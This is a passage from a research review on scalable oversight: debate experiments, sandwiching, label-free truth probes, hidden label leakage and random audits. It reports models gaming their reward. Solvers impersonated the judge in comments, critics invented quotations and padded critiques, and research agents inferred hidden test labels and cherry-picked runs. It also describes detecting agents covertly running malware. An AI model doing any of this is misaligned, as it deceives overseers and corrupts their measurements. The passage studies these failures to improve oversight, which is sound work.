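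The answer key guaranteed that one of the two debaters was right. Without a key, an overseer could still guarantee this on a yes/no question by having one debater argue yes and the other no. But on a question like how to treat a patient, both answers may be wrong, and the judge would still declare a winner.

Khan and colleagues also made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted would best persuade the judge. Neither this selection nor counting a debater's wins requires correct answers. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but in "consultancy", where a single model argues for an assigned answer, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The researchers needed the answer key to discover this difference.

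Much of debate's advantage in that experiment may have come from hiding the story from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, most of which let the judge see everything the debaters saw. Debate consistently beat consultancy, but on text questions with nothing hidden, it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly.

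#### Debaters that choose their own side

Kenton and colleagues also tried "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it would give if asked directly and the other argues for the opposite answer. When the first debater chose the wrong answer, the judge noticed much more often than in a consultancy where the consultant chose its own answer, but when it chose the correct one, the judge did somewhat worse than in that consultancy. The debater doesn't need an answer key to choose a side, but the researchers still used one to write the two options.

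Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also removed this dependence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A "proposer" writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, this setup improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower in those pairings. Leaving out the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

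Debate didn't help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate. An overseer could read transcripts to see whether a judge checks claims, but would need labelled examples to compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's.

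#### Human judges

People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, making sure that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, one of which was assigned the true statement. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the rise may come from people abandoning a false belief without learning which side was right.

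Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate first did not raise it further. Discussion can make errors less independent. In an experiment with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, copies in the minority with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while copies in the minority with a wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, discussion favored the right answer.

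Among single AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

#### Training on the judge's verdict

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, judged each solution eight times. If it accepted a solution six times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the reference answers.

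| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak when training included a critic, so an overseer would not need correct labels to decide when to stop. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising.

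The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, which fixed the problem but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Without labels, an overseer could still notice that a critic always wins, but would find it harder to tell whether a particular word limit had made the verdicts more accurate.

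Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and favouring those the judge scored highest. On ten programming questions, this made the judge accept more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the critic's most damaging arguments brought almost no further improvement. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. One likely reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each question, so its solver couldn't learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge.

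Labels can also enter through the judge. Anthropic (2023) described a version of debate in which researchers train the judge on questions with known answers, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used a trained judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge had no such training, but it could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it had some way to check the debaters' claims. When they prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the judge that could reason first.

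## Validating a method where no answers exist

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters without reference answers, but they needed those answers to find out that debate had made the solutions more accurate. An overseer could run the same training on research problems that nobody can solve, but couldn't measure the trained model's accuracy and so wouldn't know if the method had failed. Canavan and colleagues worry most about these silent failures in uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A detector that misses every case looks the same as one with nothing to detect, so its failure might stay hidden until a disaster.

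When the target domain has no known answers, researchers usually test the method in a domain that does, and hide those answers from the method. The result is informative about the target domain if the two domains are similar, the answers are correct, and none of them leaks into the method. Published work has fallen short on each of these conditions.

### Hiding the answers from people

Methods such as debate depend on a human judge, so researchers have to hide the answers from people too. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design for this, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts, who have not helped until then, check the result. Researchers can repeat this with better methods, but they are looking for one that non-experts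 could use correctly the first time, without the experts' verdict.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, and others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

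| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone, but they were poor at telling when they had succeeded. When their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. In the target domain, an overseer would have only that confidence to judge whether an answer was right.

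The experiment was also easier than the situation it imitates. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best of the five participants on each set of questions, because that person did better alone than the model did. They acknowledge both limitations.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right on MMLU when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy that involves no oversight, in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest. A person who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 55%. If the model is right 65% of the time on every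 kind of question, copying it on the other 60% raises the person's score to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%. The person then outscores the model without catching it in a mistake. This gain over the model disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

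Researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guide a model as it writes a product's requirements, and experts evaluate the document afterwards. Such a test can show that a method works for people who know less than the experts. Relying on the method for tasks beyond the experts' ability requires assuming that nothing important changes on those tasks.

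### Three properties that benchmarks usually lack

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods that need no labels from the target task still work on data more like what an overseer would face. Real data may contain features that are more prominent to the model than truth, have far more examples of one kind than the other, or include questions with no definite answer. Most benchmarks have none of these properties.

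They compared several ways of getting Llama 3.1 models to judge statements as true or false:

- **Prompting.** They gave the model no examples, examples with random labels, or examples that it had labelled itself in earlier rounds (bootstrapping).
- **Unsupervised probes.** They used contrast-consistent search (CCS) and the first principal component.
- **An easy-to-hard probe.** They trained a probe on labelled statements that one number is larger than another.

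They also tried combinations of these methods. For comparison, they included random probes, and prompts and probes with correct labels from the task itself.

#### Features more prominent than truth

In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. When the researchers added a cue to the prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because, of the three cues, it is the most prominent to the model.

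They then used naturally occurring features from LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was to judge whether a statement was left-wing, and almost every method's labels still did when the prompt was to judge whether it was factually correct. Someone who had tested only the first prompt would have concluded that the prompt determined which feature the methods labeled.

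News-site comments gave a similar result. The prompt was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

#### Unbalanced examples

An overseer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on, and won't know the exact proportion. CCS should have trouble with such an imbalance. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every text ending in "True" is a false statement and every text ending in "False" is a true one. CCS subtracts the average of each group to remove the difference between the two words, which should then also remove the difference between true and false statements.

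On GSM8K, however, CCS and the principal-component probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Both did much worse when every solution was right. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others, so its activations still vary along the truth direction after the subtraction, but nobody has tested this.

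Results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences typed by an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloads and runs a dummy malware file while appearing to do an ordinary task. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, even though its labels were about the sizes of numbers, but only 0.67 with the smaller model. The probe doesn't train on the command sequences, so the proportion of safe ones can't affect it.

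Scores on Ctrl-Z were already low with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute this to prominent features such as length. A weaker model also wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could use this difference as a shortcut, so a good score doesn't prove that it recognised malice.

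#### Questions without a definite answer

The last test used the mixture of GSM8K solutions and political claims described earlier, where a good method would be confident only about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues measured

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for GSM8K and for politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

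| Scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about politics | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 94% |
| Equally confident about both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Mostly separating mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5% |

Every method that used no labels from the task scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS failed by learning to separate mathematical solutions from political claims, and bootstrapping failed by marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

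#### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the results in two ways. First, they combined 128 or 256 unsupervised probes, reversing any that disagreed with the rest on most examples. They hoped that a large collection would include some probes that track truth, even if the most prominent feature is something else. Second, they used easy labels, which they hoped would rule out irrelevant features. They trained one probe on the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons together, and they weighted the probes in a collection by their AUROC on those comparisons, with weights proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). A probe that scores 0.9 then counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6.

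Some of these combinations helped, but none worked reliably on all three challenges. Collections of principal components were the only methods whose labels on LIAR matched accuracy better than they matched political leaning, but they didn't avoid the toxicity problem in the news comments. Cluster normalisation had greatly improved CCS on Mistral 7B, but it did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion.

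The experiments left out methods that fine-tune the model, including weak-to-strong supervision, so those may be more robust. Canavan and colleagues also concede that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic, and that some methods could separate the two because they differ so obviously. They did not study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. They recommend testing new methods on data with these three properties, but warn that real tasks could have others nobody has thought of.

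### Test labels that may be wrong

Research on detecting human lies often tests methods on labels that researchers can't fully verify. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that classify people's statements as truthful or deceptive. The average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 12.5% of the reports used statements that could be fully verified, such as descriptions of a video the researchers had also seen. In another 38%, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check whether each one complied.

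Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with these unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones, after adjusting for other differences between datasets. They suggest that telling people whether to lie or be truthful may separate truth from lies more cleanly. Real liars often mix true details into a false story, and honest people sometimes add false ones.

Poor labels can also lower measured accuracy. When researchers inferred lies from plausible evidence, such as a court's verdict, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with verifiable labels. When they used weaker evidence, such as a reader's impression, the estimated drop was 69.4 points, which would put accuracy far below guessing. Loconte and colleagues advise caution about this figure because nearly all those labels came from one kind of online data, and the analysis can't separate the effect of the labels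 from the effect of the data.

A test can be easier than it looks. One widely used collection pairs genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones that researchers paid crowd workers to write, so a program can do well by recognising where a review came from, without detecting deception. A quarter of all the reports in the literature review used this collection. Only 24% of the programs were tested on a separate dataset, where predicted accuracy was 4.7 points lower.

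### A checklist for hidden labels

Correct answers can also enter a supposedly label-free method through choices that a paper barely mentions. Six questions catch most of these:

1. **Who chose the sign?** Canavan and colleagues used the test labels.
2. **Who chose the layer?** *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects made-up answers from the activations of a second model. Using the last layer instead of one chosen with labelled examples lowered the AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078.
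3. **Who chose the prompt?** *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that earlier work had picked prompts using extra labelled examples. Choosing with only the few examples in the prompt gave accuracy 5 to 7 points below that of the best prompt.
4. **Who set the threshold?** Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that learn from labelled photos, for example, and then have to classify unlabelled drawings. To test label-free ways of picking a good classifier, they first discarded any with less than 98% of a baseline's accuracy on the labelled images. They had calculated the 98% from the classifiers that did best on the supposedly unlabelled ones.
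5. **Who decided when to stop training?** In weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the correct labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. It also beat stopping according to the weak labels by 10 points.
6. **Who chose which result to publish?** In an extreme case, one of the AI agents in the automated study by Wen and colleagues trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

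The agents also worked out the hidden labels by changing their answer to a single test question, resubmitting everything, and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that automated research is comparatively safe when an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, because flawed human judgement can let errors through. But agents can exploit an objective score, and in that later project Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts for leaked labels and cherry-picked results.

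People make similar choices, often without reporting them. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers on adapting classifiers to unlabelled images, 35 of which had published code. For 30 of those, the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six of the 35 reported using specific label-free selection methods, but the code for five of these six used the labels.

#### Choosing settings without labels

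Without the hidden labels, a selection rule can pick a model far worse than the best available. Musgrave and colleagues tested a rule that scores models higher when their predictions are individually confident but vary across images. It picked a model with 54.1% accuracy on a task that moves from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, where the best available model had 95.2%. Another rule, which scores models higher for grouping similar images closely, picked one with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits. That rule gives an excellent score to a model that puts every image in the same group.

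A year later, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared selection rules on a million saved versions of models. For six of the ten training algorithms, the best rule on average was to pick the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled images. This rule worked poorly on some datasets, where accuracy on the labelled images didn't predict accuracy on the unlabelled ones.

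*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives an example for probes that estimate a model's confidence. It chooses the settings that make a probe's predictions vary most on easy questions, because a probe that is confident about everything can't flag a doubtful answer. This variation correlated well with performance, though the researchers needed labels to establish this.

### Getting some answers in the target domain

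An overseer may be able to obtain a few known answers in the target domain, for example by planting them. A company could insert known malicious command sequences into its AI agents' real work and count how many its detector flags. It would learn the detection rate for the planted kind of attack without labelling anything else. But real attacks may look different from the planted ones.

Waiting for the outcome is more realistic, because the cases are genuine. A forecast that a bill will pass by December gets a label in December without extra work. But the overseer has to act on the forecast before then, and may have replaced the model by the time the label arrives. Results on questions that resolve within a month are also weak evidence of whether a model can predict the effects of a policy over 20 years. Bowman and colleagues favor using experts partly because experts can avoid this delay,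 catching mistakes before those mistakes affect the outside world.

#### Auditing a random sample

If experts can settle a question at great expense, the overseer can pay them to check a random sample of the model's answers. Suppose they check 300. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. An overseer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. The same reasoning gives limits for other results:

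| Errors among 300 answers | Observed error rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 10% | 13.3% |

These limits are the same whether the model has given ten thousand answers or ten million. They are also tighter than those from the general formula Uzunoğlu and colleagues used for filtered labels, which would give 7.1% for a sample of 300 with no errors.

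Of these remedies, a random audit gives the most direct evidence because it measures performance on the target task itself. It is much less useful for rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, and it would take about 30,000 audited answers with no catastrophe to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. For rare problems, it makes more sense to audit the cases a detector flags to find out how many are false alarms, and to use planted cases to estimate how many it misses.

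The experts' mistakes also carry over into the audit, and its results apply only to the kinds of questions in the sample. The limits no longer hold if the overseer adjusts the method to do better on the same 300 answers. Musgrave and colleagues argue that anyone with labels from the target domain should train on them, because some labelled data is better than none. That may produce a better model, but the overseer then needs a fresh sample to find out how good it is.

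Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each rule out a possible answer. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate a model's performance. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, each equally likely. A model with accuracy a will pick the ruled-out option at a rate of (1 − a)/3. If it does so on 10% of questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%, although nobody has identified the correct answers. The estimate will be too high if experts mostly rule out obviously wrong options, because a good model rarely picks those.

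#### Checks with a known failure rate

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so no sampling is needed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a less strict method for a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. The decision depends only on whether the answer passes a series of checks, not on how persuasive the model is. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one in four and the checks are independent, the chance that a false claim passes five of them is at most 1 in 1,024.

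This limit holds even if the model is trying to deceive the person, as long as the limit for each check also holds in that case. Somebody has to design the checks and establish how often they fail, which is feasible for a calculation or a quotation. Nobody knows how to do this for a claim such as "this economic policy will work", although it might be possible for some of the calculations behind that claim.
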